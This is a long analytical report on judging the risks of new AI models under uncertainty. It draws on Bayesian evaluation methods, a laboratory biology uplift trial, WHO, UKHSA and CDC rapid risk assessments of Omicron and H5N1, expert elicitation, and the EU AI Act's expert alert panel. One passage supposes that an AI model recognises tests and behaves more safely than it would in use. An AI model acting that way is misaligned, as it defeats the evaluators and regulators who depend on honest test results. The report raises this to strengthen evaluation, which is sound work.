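The method also handles thresholds better than a single score does. Suppose officials require stronger safeguards when the success rate exceeds 25%. Luettgau and colleagues use this figure to show that it would be odd to call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. After 10 attempts, the probability that the true rate exceeds 25% is 46%, and after 40 it is 55%. The 30 additional attempts narrow the interval considerably, but the officials would still have to decide under uncertainty.

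*Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends the same arithmetic to tasks with several grades instead of pass or fail. It also allows the prior to include earlier evidence "when justified", and the hardest part is deciding whether it is.

### Borrowing from the previous model

On release day, the best available evidence about a new model may be the test results of its predecessor. Luettgau and colleagues suggest storing such results and using them as priors for the next evaluation, or using one model to predict another from the same developer. An older model is only partly informative, so its results should count for less. A power prior does this by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power *a*₀ between 0 and 1. For *k*₀ successes and *f*₀ failures by the older model, the starting point becomes

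Beta(1 + *a*₀*k*₀, 1 + *a*₀*f*₀)

With *a*₀ = 0.1, 100 old attempts count as ten. If the two models really are alike, this narrows the interval at no cost.

Pooling a new model's results with another model's can make the new model look much less capable than it is. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws (1.7%), while Claude Mythos Preview exploited 17.5%. Suppose testers had only had time to try Mythos Preview on 40 of the flaws, and it had succeeded on seven, which is the same rate. They would have estimated 19% if they ignored the Opus 4.6 results and 2% if they gave them full weight. Even at one-tenth weight, the estimate would have been 7%, with a 95% interval reaching only to about 12%. The testers would have reported a precise figure that was less than half the true one, because the 898 Opus 4.6 attempts would still have counted as about 90, more than twice the 40 attempts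 by Mythos Preview.

Officials most need to hear about a model that breaks the trend, but borrowing from its predecessor's results hides the break. One safeguard is to assign some probability to the old results being irrelevant. Suppose the testers began 95% sure that Mythos Preview would match Opus 4.6, and considered every success rate equally likely if it didn't. Seven successes in 40 attempts would leave them only about 1% sure of a match, and their estimate of the success rate would be close to 19%. But one success in five attempts would still leave them 90% sure. With this kind of prior, dozens of attempts would correct a mistaken assumption that the models match, but testers may not have that many results in the first few days.

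Pilditch offers a milder form of borrowing. Users of AISI's software can centre the prior on an earlier result but keep it wide, so that the data outweigh a wrong guess after roughly 10 to 20 test questions.

Results from older models can also distort the choice of questions. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, cite a finding that using past results to pick a small, informative set of questions rarely worked better than random sampling for stronger models. A random sample is probably safer for a model that may be the strongest yet.

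### When to stop testing

Most evaluators decide in advance how many times to run each question, and they keep going even after the result is clear. Pilditch describes AISI's alternative, a program called optstop that ends testing once the 97% interval is narrower than a chosen width (five percentage points by default) or has stopped shrinking. It decides separately for single questions and for whole groups of them, so testers can use the saved computing power where they are still uncertain.

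To test it, Pilditch used three kinds of score (pass or fail, ordered grades and continuous scores) at low, medium and high levels of performance. Each of the nine combinations had about 200 questions, run ten times. The program completed all of the roughly 2,000 runs per combination but recorded when it would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of them. Stopping early would have changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest change was 0.022. Pass-or-fail tests saved fewer runs than continuous scores because each pass-or-fail run carries less information.

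When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop by default multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether to stop, to avoid missing rare successes. In a simulation with a true rate of 0.65%, the program stopped after 120 runs without this safeguard and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. However, the simulation applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%. With the default threshold of 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it.

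A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In another of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to the limits of finite samples and notes that the program guarantees an interval's width but not its accuracy. Anyone who publishes such an interval in a rapid assessment should treat it as somewhat too narrow.

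The savings apply mainly to large sets of cheap questions. On a single task that a model completes half the time, narrowing the interval to five points would take about 1,900 independent attempts. A cyber range run with Opus 4.6 cost $85, so that many runs would cost about $160,000. Ten attempts at a range are too few to meet the default target, so the program would help mainly by freeing money and time from the question benchmarks for more range runs.

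### Predicting many attempts from a few

An attacker may be able to try a task 60 times when the evaluator could run only five attempts. The direct approach uses each task's observed success rate, which is unreliable after so few attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% will fail all five attempts 77% of the time. The direct approach then estimates its chance of success as zero, even though 60 attempts would very probably include a success.

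Tironi and colleagues instead estimate how success rates vary across all the tasks, using a mixture of beta distributions, and use that estimate to calculate the results of longer series of attempts. They tested the method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, each with 80 recorded attempts per task as the reference. From five attempts per task, they predicted the chance of succeeding on all 60 attempts, and the chance of at least one success, averaged over series of one to 60 attempts. On 3,600 graduate-level science questions, the average error fell from 13.7 percentage points with the direct approach to 1.4. On two collections of competition mathematics, it fell from 12.9 to 4.8 and from 14.8 to 6.6.

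The method is useful only for extrapolation, because direct counting is more accurate when evaluators already have as many attempts as they are asking about. The intervals were also wide when there were few tasks. With 30 tasks and five attempts at each, they spanned 25 to 30 points, although they contained the reference value for all 20 models. Tironi and colleagues used only reasoning benchmarks and assumed that attempts are independent. Their predictions would be too low for an attacker who learns from each failure, and too high if the target blocks intruders after the first alarm.

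### The biology trial

The methods described so far all make better use of computer-based tests, but they cannot show whether a model helps a person do something dangerous in the physical world. That requires an uplift study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one for laboratory biology. Benchmarks had already given cause for concern by then. METR notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own fields.

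The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked with harmless materials and without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests.

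The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On cell culture alone, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

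So few people finished that the trial could provide little evidence on its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They then fitted a hierarchical statistical model to all five tasks, which allowed for differences in skill between participants and partially pooled the effect of AI across tasks. For the three core tasks, the estimated ratio became 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). For a typical task of this kind, including ones outside the trial, it was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. In a separate analysis of how far participants got, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps.

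Pooling roughly halved the width of the interval for the core tasks on a ratio scale and moved the estimate from slight harm to modest help. The change of direction deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Cell culture had by far the most successes of the three core tasks, so it probably accounts for much of the pooled benefit. On DNA assembly, models often gave participants wrong sequences and materials. If AI helps people grow cells but not assemble DNA, an average across tasks overstates its help with DNA assembly, the step that stops most people.

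A second study shows why analysts should not pool every result labelled "uplift". *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (2.63 to 6.87) when answering questions at a computer. Averaging this with the laboratory figure, weighted only by precision, would give an uplift of about 2.8, which does not describe performance on either task.

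The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after it began. They warned that it might not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gave a specific reason to discount the results. It analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 models had often given incorrect advice, such as the wrong DNA fragments or the wrong way to assemble them. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The analysis does not measure how much better novices would now do in the lab, but more accurate advice removes one obstacle that held them back in 2025.

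An assessor who applied the upper limit of 2.62 to a model from late 2026 would be giving the old trial full weight. If the trial had a weight of 0.2 instead, its 153 participants would count as about 31, and the interval for a typical task would run from roughly a third of the success rate without AI to almost six times that rate.

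## How health agencies judge a new virus before the data are in

Health agencies often have to judge how dangerous a new virus is before anyone has done the relevant studies. Unlike the bodies that test AI models, they have written procedures for this. The procedures set out when an assessment starts, who makes it, what it covers and how the assessors express their confidence. The World Health Organization (WHO) still bases its practice on its 2012 manual, *Rapid Risk Assessment of Acute Public Health Events*.

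### An answer within 72 hours

The process begins with a signal, such as a laboratory report or a news story about unexplained deaths. WHO asks the country concerned to verify it. Under WHO's *Emergency response framework* (2024), the country should reply within 24 hours. If it doesn't, WHO can assess the event anyway, and does so when the event may, for instance, have serious consequences and overwhelm the local authorities.

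WHO aims to finish its risk assessment within 72 hours after an event is verified. The team includes staff from WHO's country, regional and headquarters offices, and must include people who know epidemiology, the particular hazard and emergency management. Governments supply data but have no right to approve the conclusion, which is WHO's own opinion.

The team starts by choosing a few questions, such as how likely a disease is to reach a major city and what would happen if it did. To answer them, it looks at the hazard (what is causing the illness), the exposure (how many people have come into contact with it and how many of those are susceptible) and the context (conditions that raise or lower the risk, such as hospital quality and local beliefs about disease). It then places the event on a grid of likelihood against consequences, which gives a risk level from low to very high.

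In one of WHO's worked examples, 22 people near a border have a severe respiratory disease and seven have died. Cases are still appearing after 17 days, nobody knows the cause, and local health care is poor. The assessment team judges further spread highly likely and its consequences severe, so it rates the risk as high. But the team's confidence is only low to medium, because the report comes from a single health worker who may be passing on a rumour. WHO stresses that low confidence does not make an assessment bad, since it reflects the information available at the time.

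An official who reads "high risk, low confidence" knows to take precautions while looking for better data. CAISI used "probably" in its report on GLM-5.2 without explaining it, which was less useful.

Under WHO's *Assessment and Grading* rules, a high or very high risk must go to a separate step called grading, which determines the size of WHO's own response. WHO also has a "no regrets" policy of sending enough staff and money at the start of an emergency, even if less turns out to be needed. It has decided in advance that it prefers false alarms to missed dangers, so nobody has to debate that choice during an outbreak.

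WHO updates its assessment of an event as needed and numbers each version. Its *Rapid risk assessment* page lists a second version for the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda on 26 May 2026 and a third, which added neighbouring countries, on 9 June. Its global assessment of mpox had reached version six by February. The assessment team decides at the outset how often to update, but may do so sooner if new information arrives.

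The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) has a similar method, in which assessors fill in a standard information table and then rank the risk by probability and impact. ECDC's *Operational tool on rapid risk assessment methodology* (2019) distinguishes this rapid assessment from the comprehensive ones that come later, often with a systematic review of the research. WHO now offers governments an even faster procedure for the first hours of an event. WHO's *User manual for the Quick and Immediate Risk Assessment (QIRA) algorithm* covers five topics, links the result to actions agreed in advance, and lets officials start before they have verified the event.

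These grids are crude. On WHO's suggested scale, a 28% chance is "unlikely" and a 31% chance is "likely". A 31% chance of 1,000 cases can therefore rank above a 28% chance of 2,000 if both fall in the same consequence band. The bottom band is a bigger problem for rare disasters. It covers everything below 5%, so the probability of a disaster could rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 25 without changing its rating. *Towards more transparent risk assessment of communicable diseases*, which evaluated past assessments, proposes that experts estimate numerically how likely a disease is to arrive and how far it would spread, and state their uncertainty about each estimate.

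### What WHO knew about Omicron

South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant to WHO on 24 November 2021. Two days later, WHO named it Omicron and designated it a variant of concern, the more serious of its two categories. The earliest confirmed infection known at the time was detected in a sample taken on 9 November.

WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021) shows how little evidence the agency had when it classified the variant. Omicron had many mutations, including some worrying ones, and preliminary data suggested that it reinfected people more often than earlier variants. Cases were rising in almost every South African province. Laboratories could track the variant without sequencing each sample, because one common PCR test failed to detect one of its three target genes in Omicron. By that measure, Omicron was spreading faster than earlier variants had in previous surges.

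When WHO named Omicron a variant of concern, it had no data showing that the variant made people sicker, and its rules did not require any. A variant qualifies if it spreads more easily or changes the pattern of the epidemic for the worse, causes more severe disease, or makes vaccines, treatments, tests or public health measures less effective. WHO's advisers relied on the change in the epidemic, the criterion for which evidence arrives earliest. If the rules had also required evidence of severity, WHO would have had to wait weeks.

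In *Update on Omicron* (2021), published on 28 November, WHO said it was not yet clear whether the variant spread more easily or caused worse disease. Hospital admissions were rising in South Africa, but this could have been because more people were infected. Many of the first cases were students, who tend to have mild disease, so early reports of mild illness were weak evidence of the variant's severity. WHO expected it to take "days to several weeks" to understand severity. It still rated the overall global risk as very high because the variant might spread more easily and resist immunity, according to WHYY's *The World Health Organization warns of very high risk*.

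### Separate ratings for spread, immunity and severity

Six months before Omicron appeared, the British authorities had decided how to rate new variants. Public Health England's *Risk assessment framework for SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2021) listed indicators such as severity and transmissibility, described the evidence required for each level, and defined the confidence grades. Confidence was low if there was little evidence, the evidence was poor, or experts disagreed, and high if there was good evidence from several reliable sources and experts agreed.

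The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which had taken over this work, published its first Omicron ratings on 3 December in *Risk assessment for SARS-CoV-2 variant* (2021). The table tracks three of the indicators. Green is the most reassuring rating and red the most worrying. The second word in each entry is UKHSA's confidence in the rating.

| Date | Transmissibility | Immune escape | Severity |
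|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December | Amber, low | Red, low | Insufficient data |
| 8 December | Amber, low | Red, moderate | Insufficient data |
| 15 December | Amber, low | Red, high | Insufficient data |
| 22 December | Amber, low | Red, high | Green, low |
| 12 January | Amber, low | Red, high | Adults: green, high; children: amber, low |

UKHSA rated immune escape red from the start, and only its confidence in that rating changed. On 3 December, it relied mainly on the mutations, computer models of the virus's structure and experience with other variants. It stated that it had no evidence of escape from vaccines. Under the May framework, structural data alone would have justified only the second of four levels, so UKHSA had either revised the scale or decided that this many mutations called for an exception. By 15 December, it had antibody tests from several laboratories and data on how well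 vaccines were working in Britain, and it had observed a rise in reinfections.

On 8 December, UKHSA added a "growth advantage" indicator and rated it red with high confidence. Omicron was clearly outcompeting Delta, the dominant variant, but it may have done so because it spread more easily between people or because it could infect people who were immune to Delta. The new indicator let UKHSA report the advantage it had measured without having to explain it. The transmissibility rating did not change in five weeks, even though cases rose enormously, because the additional cases did not help distinguish between the two explanations.

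UKHSA gave no severity rating for almost three weeks after its first assessment. On 15 December it said it saw "no signal" of a difference in virulence between Omicron and Delta. A week later, it had three British analyses that showed a moderately lower risk of hospital admission for Omicron, in line with South African data. It then rated severity green, but with low confidence because few Omicron patients were in hospital, the variant had hardly reached older people, and there were no data on deaths.

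The lower risk might also have been due more to the patients' immunity than to the virus. Imperial College London's *Some reduction in hospitalisation for Omicron v Delta in England* (2021) reported that 17.3% of England's population had already tested positive. If tests had caught only a third of infections, more than half the population might have had the virus before Omicron arrived. Immunity would then have accounted for some of the lower risk, and a less immune population could not have counted on the same result.

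UKHSA's *SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern and variants under investigation in England* (2021) gave firmer numbers on 31 December. By then, hospitals in England had admitted 815 people with laboratory-confirmed Omicron. The analysis used hazard ratios, which compare how often two groups reach an outcome over the same period, and adjusted for differences such as age and vaccination. Omicron patients had about half the risk Delta patients had of going to emergency care or being admitted (hazard ratio 0.53), and about a third of the risk of being admitted from an emergency department (0.33). UKHSA scheduled its next risk assessment for 14 January, and the next one is dated 12 January.

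UKHSA raised its confidence in the adult rating to high in that assessment. It now had more than one updated analysis, supported by preliminary animal studies and laboratory work. It also rated children separately, because hospitals were admitting more of them and nobody had yet compared Omicron with Delta in that age group. The separate rating was sensible, but making it amber was confusing. The entry next to it read "insufficient data", which in December had meant no colour, and a reader could have mistaken the amber rating for a finding that Omicron was as severe as Delta.

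### Which early judgements held

*Comparative analysis of the risks of hospitalisation and death associated with SARS-CoV-2* (Nyberg, Ferguson and colleagues, 2022) later examined 1.5 million cases in England. The results supported the red rating for immune escape. People with a documented earlier infection made up 9.6% of the Omicron cases and 1.3% of the Delta cases. The results also supported the green rating for adult severity. Across all ages, the hazard ratio for Omicron relative to Delta was 0.41 for hospital admission and 0.31 for death.

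Assessing children separately also turned out to be right, because a single severity rating for the whole population would have hidden how they differed from adults. For children under ten, the ratio for admission was 1.10 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.42), with no sign of the reduction seen in adults.

The early figures were less reliable than the ratings. UKHSA's December ratio for admission was 0.33, with an interval of 0.30 to 0.37, which doesn't overlap with Nyberg and colleagues' interval of 0.39 to 0.43. Different definitions of admission may partly explain this, but anyone who treated 0.37 as the upper limit would have been too optimistic.

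After UKHSA's "no signal" remark of 15 December, further data did show a difference in severity. Among unvaccinated people, where vaccines could not affect the comparison, the ratio for admission was 0.30, which suggests that the virus itself was considerably milder. UKHSA had warned that its data were insufficient and had not claimed that the variants were equally virulent. Still, readers can easily mistake "no signal" from a handful of patients for a finding of no difference, just as they can mistake an AI model's failure in ten attempts for proof that it cannot do the task.

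A milder virus can still fill hospitals if it spreads fast enough. At a hazard ratio of 0.41, 2.4 times as many Omicron cases as Delta cases would cause the same number of hospital admissions, and an epidemic that doubles every three days grows that much in less than four days. ECDC's *Rapid Risk Assessment* of December 2021 made this argument in rating the overall risk very high, and explained that the rating would stand even if the disease proved less severe. The early warnings from WHO and ECDC therefore did not depend on Omicron being more dangerous to each patient.

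The ratings were relative, which limits how long they are useful. Amber first meant about the same as Delta or the original virus, depending on the indicator. When BA.2, a variant related to Omicron, began to spread in early 2022, UKHSA made the original Omicron the new baseline, so amber then meant "about the same as Omicron". The colours in the two assessments were therefore on different scales, much as "four months behind the frontier" describes a different level of ability each year.

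### Scoring viruses that have not yet spread

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses its *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* (IRAT) to assess influenza viruses that circulate in animals but not in people. CDC separately assesses the risk that a virus will gain the ability to spread from person to person (emergence) and the harm it could do if that happened (impact). A virus can be likely to emerge but fairly mild, or the reverse.

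Experts score the virus from 1 to 10 on ten criteria. Four concern the virus itself: its genetic variation, how well it binds to receptors on human cells, whether it spreads between laboratory animals, and whether antiviral drugs work against it. Three concern people: their existing immunity, the severity of the disease, and how closely the virus matches available vaccines. The other three are human infections, animal infections, and the virus's geographical range in animals.

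CDC averages the experts' scores for each criterion, multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the results. The weights come from ranking the criteria by importance, with a different ranking for each question. Human infections count most for emergence, and the severity of disease counts most for impact. With ten criteria, the one ranked *k*th gets the weight

*w*ₖ = (1/10) × (1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/10)

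The top criterion therefore has 29% of the weight, the next two have 19% and 14%, and the last has 1%.

In August 2024, CDC published its assessment of an H5N1 bird flu virus that had infected a dairy worker in Texas. CDC rated the virus moderate for both emergence and impact. The emergence score was 5.79, in the lower half of the moderate band, which runs from 4.0 to 7.9 according to *CDC raises bird flu risk assessment* (Becker's Hospital Review). The band is so wide that the virus could have scored three points higher on each of the three most heavily weighted criteria, raising its emergence score by 1.9 to about 7.7, and CDC would still have called the risk moderate.

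Experts can skip criteria they don't know enough about to score. For an earlier H5N1 assessment, CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT)* report explains that each expert scored between one and ten criteria, depending on their expertise. This keeps guesses by non-specialists out of the averages, but some averages may then come from only a few people. Skipping criteria also can't make up for an experiment that nobody has done. Suppose a virus scores 5 on nine criteria and nobody has tested the one ranked second. Its total could be from 4.2 to 6.0, depending on the missing result. Publishing that range would be more honest than filling the gap with a 5, and would show which experiment to do next.

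A weighted sum also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. A virus that scores 1 on the criteria ranked second and third and 8 on all the rest would total 5.65, close to the Texas virus's 5.79. But if one of those low scores means the virus can hardly infect human airways, its high scores elsewhere won't help it start a pandemic. When several conditions must all be met, multiplying their probabilities describes the danger better than adding points. Any combined score for an AI model has the same problem if the model is excellent at writing exploits but cannot keep track of a long attack.

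The scores are hard to verify. Marc Lipsitch and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that no influenza pandemic had followed the detection of a closely related precursor in an animal or a person. The past century or so has also had only a handful of flu pandemics, too few to test ten weights.

CDC (2024) states that the tool "does not predict future pandemics" and does not assess the immediate risk to the public, which the agency considered low when it published the Texas score. A separate CDC assessment, *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2025), rated the current risk from H5N1 as low for the general population and moderate to high for people in contact with infected animals, with moderate confidence. The different ratings are compatible because they concern different people and periods. A single rating for an AI model's risk would have to combine these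 separate risks.

The tool is also slow. CDC had started work on the Texas virus by May 2024 and published its results in August. For two later H5N1 viruses, from California and Washington, experts submitted their scores on 14 March 2025 and CDC (2025) published the results seven weeks later, on 2 May. IRAT is better suited to deciding which viruses deserve vaccine research than to guiding the first week of an emergency.

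### Combining expert judgements

When data are scarce, an assessment depends heavily on experts, who often disagree. The simplest way to combine their answers is to weight them equally, as CDC does, but the result still depends on the kind of average. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The mean is 7.3%, with six points coming from the last expert. The median is 1%, and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 1.5%. An agency should choose the kind of average before seeing the answers, because choosing afterward can make the risk look seven times larger or smaller, as in this example.

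Another approach gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, experts answer questions in their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, they give a low estimate, a median and a high estimate, chosen so that they think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low estimate and a 5% chance of being above the high one. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, about one of 20 true values should fall below the low estimate, nine between the low estimate and the median, nine between the median and the high estimate, and one above the high estimate.

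The method scores each expert by the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large. An expert with counts of 1, 10, 7 and 2 scores about 0.7. One with counts of 6, 5, 4 and 5 scores about 0.00001, because 11 of the 20 answers fell outside the expert's ranges when only two should have. The second expert would have almost no influence on the result, however eminent they were. Experts also get more weight for narrower ranges, so they cannot do well simply by giving wide ones.

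Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this on 33 professional studies in 2017, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Weights based on performance did better than equal weights in 26 studies. This is good evidence for questions similar to the test questions, although Cooke invented the method. Nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes to test experts on, so organisers would have to use near-term questions, such as next month's benchmark scores. An expert who predicts those well may be no better at judging what criminals will do.

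A third approach is to let experts revise their answers. In the Delphi method, they answer privately, see the group's answers and often the reasons for them, without names, and then answer again. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Anonymity matters because people in an open meeting may defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. Experts who have read the same papers can still all make the same mistake, so agreement after discussion doesn't prove accuracy.

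In a survey published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records about AI and biological risk. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory. All three estimates would be "very unlikely" on WHO's scale, so the rating would not have changed when the estimated risk rose fivefold.

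Most of the panel expected models to reach that level on the test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 reached it in April 2025, before the institute had published the survey. The specialists were badly wrong about the question that could be checked, which is a reason to treat their estimate of the epidemic risk with caution. Asking for a conditional estimate also proved useful. When it turned out that the condition had already been met, the 1.5% estimate was available without a new panel.

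A median can hide large disagreements. In the same institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists and proven forecasters debated for months, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments. At the end, the specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. A pooled figure would represent neither group. When groups still disagree after discussion, an assessment should report both estimates and explain what the disagreement is about.

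### How far the comparison with AI goes

The largest difference between assessing a new virus and assessing a new AI model is access to the evidence. Any laboratory with a patient's sample can sequence a virus, and WHO asks countries to put the sequences in a public database. British scientists found Omicron in such a database on 23 November, according to UKHSA, a day before South Africa reported the variant to WHO. With a closed AI model, the developer decides who may test it and on what terms. WHO doesn't need any government's approval for its conclusions, but METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol. Governments can withhold data from WHO, but they can't stop a virus from spreading to a country that will share its data. Open-weight models are more like viruses in this respect, because anyone can examine them after release.

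Laboratories can detect changes in a virus by reading its genome, which is how UKHSA knew that BA.2 needed a new assessment. A developer can change a closed model or its safeguards without any visible sign, and AISI's first results for Claude Mythos Preview described an older version than the one Anthropic's partners had. But a developer can often recall or repair a closed model, which nobody could do with Omicron.

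A virus also does not behave differently because someone is studying it. Laboratory results and model predictions can still mislead. For example, structural models predicted that Omicron would bind very strongly to human cells, but by 22 December laboratory tests had failed to confirm this. The error was in the models, and better experiments could correct it. If an AI model recognises a test and acts more safely than it would in use, repeating the test would only measure that safer behaviour more precisely.

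AI evaluators have a great advantage over epidemiologists because they can repeat their tests. UKHSA had to wait for people to catch Omicron and fall ill, and more funding could not have produced hospital data in the first week. AI evaluators can often run 100 attempts instead of ten within days. They can also change one condition at a time, such as the token limit or the safeguards, while epidemiologists had to adjust statistically for age, vaccination and unrecorded past infections.

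The epidemiologists could measure actual harm. About 30% of community PCR tests in England used a method that could identify probable Omicron cases, and national records linked those cases to hospital admissions and deaths. AI has no equivalent of that PCR test, because a phishing email or a piece of malicious code rarely shows which model helped to write it. The closest equivalent to hospital records is developers' monitoring of their own users, which doesn't cover downloaded open-weight models.

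## Panels that can warn before a full evaluation

Since 2 August 2026, a panel of 60 experts has had the legal power to send the EU's AI Office a warning, called a "qualified alert", about an AI model before anyone has fully tested it. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. The panel has only a legal standard, a vote and a deadline for the AI Office's reply, without the fixed templates that health agencies use for early judgements.

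### Who sits on the EU panel

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 for two years, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits each country to three experts on the panel and requires at least four-fifths to come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 members, of whom 11 come from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. Most members work at universities. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland, and the members include Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*.

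Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The stricter 2024 draft rules barred any "financial or other interests" in a developer. The *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, asked the Commission to go further and disqualify anyone who declared a conflict, but the Commission relaxed the rule instead. Experts now declare their other interests publicly, and the Commission considers possible conflicts when it assigns tasks. A stricter rule might have excluded some of the few people who have tested unreleased models. Two members, Michael Chen and Hjalmar Wijk, have worked at METR, which depends on developers for access.

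The panel is less independent of the Commission, which selects the experts and appoints one of them as chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure before they are adopted. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that one member, Alessandro Abate, is also Lead Scientific Adviser, a post in the AI Office. He therefore advises the body that would receive his panel's alerts. However, members may prepare alerts on their own initiative, so the AI Office cannot prevent an alert simply by not requesting one.

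### "Reason to suspect"

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" either of two things:

- A general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level".
- A model meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains the second ground. The law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also classify a model for other reasons, such as its number of users. Classification gives the developer further duties, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. This ground is mainly useful for a model that the Commission has overlooked, because it adds nothing for one that already has the classification.

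Under the first ground, the panel must identify a specific risk, but it does not have to show that harm is likely or even that the model has failed a test. The British and American finding that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks would probably be enough, since Europe has many such networks. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by eight months would not be enough, because it does not point to a specific danger.

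The law does not set a probability threshold for "reason to suspect", so one expert might vote for an alert at a 10% chance of danger and another might wait for 50%, and both would be following the rule.

An alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel may add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself. It does not have to state its confidence, list the missing evidence or set a date for review. An alert based on hundreds of test runs could therefore look much like one based on a single run, unless the panel chose to report the number of runs.

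At least 31 of the 60 members must vote for an alert. The draft rules required a larger, "qualified" majority. *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, argued that this was too high a bar for a step that does not itself classify a model, and that it could lead to deadlock. The final rules require a simple majority of all members, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If only 45 experts took part, 31 votes would be 69% of them. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by silence, in which a proposal passes unless members object. This could save time when a model has just come out.

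### What the AI Office can do with an alert

The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do with an alert. It can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model itself or ask the developer to take measures, which can include withdrawing the model. If it does none of these, it must close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete. The Office can push back the deadline by asking for more information at any point before it decides, because that makes the alert incomplete again.

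Recital 163 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory introduction, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations". Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers. An alert requires the AI Office to make a decision but not to investigate.

Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk once an official evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The panel's suspicion can start that evaluation but cannot replace it. Requiring stronger evidence for stronger action is sensible because a false alarm does little damage if it leads only to a request for documents, but could do a great deal if it leads to the withdrawal of a useful model.

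These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, when most of the EU AI Act, including Article 90, began to apply (*Article 113*). *Article 68*, which provides for the panel, had already applied for a year. During that year, developers of general-purpose models had obligations, but the Commission could not formally investigate them, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

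Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to fill this gap with the panel's alerts until its own full powers took effect. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until ten months into that year. An earlier alert would probably have lacked legal force anyway, since Article 90 did not yet apply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and independent testing. The Office did not name the companies that received them. If the answers are inadequate, it can then evaluate a model. The detailed procedure for evaluations was still a draft in April. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, asked for "significant improvements" to the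 draft in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026).

### No public alert so far

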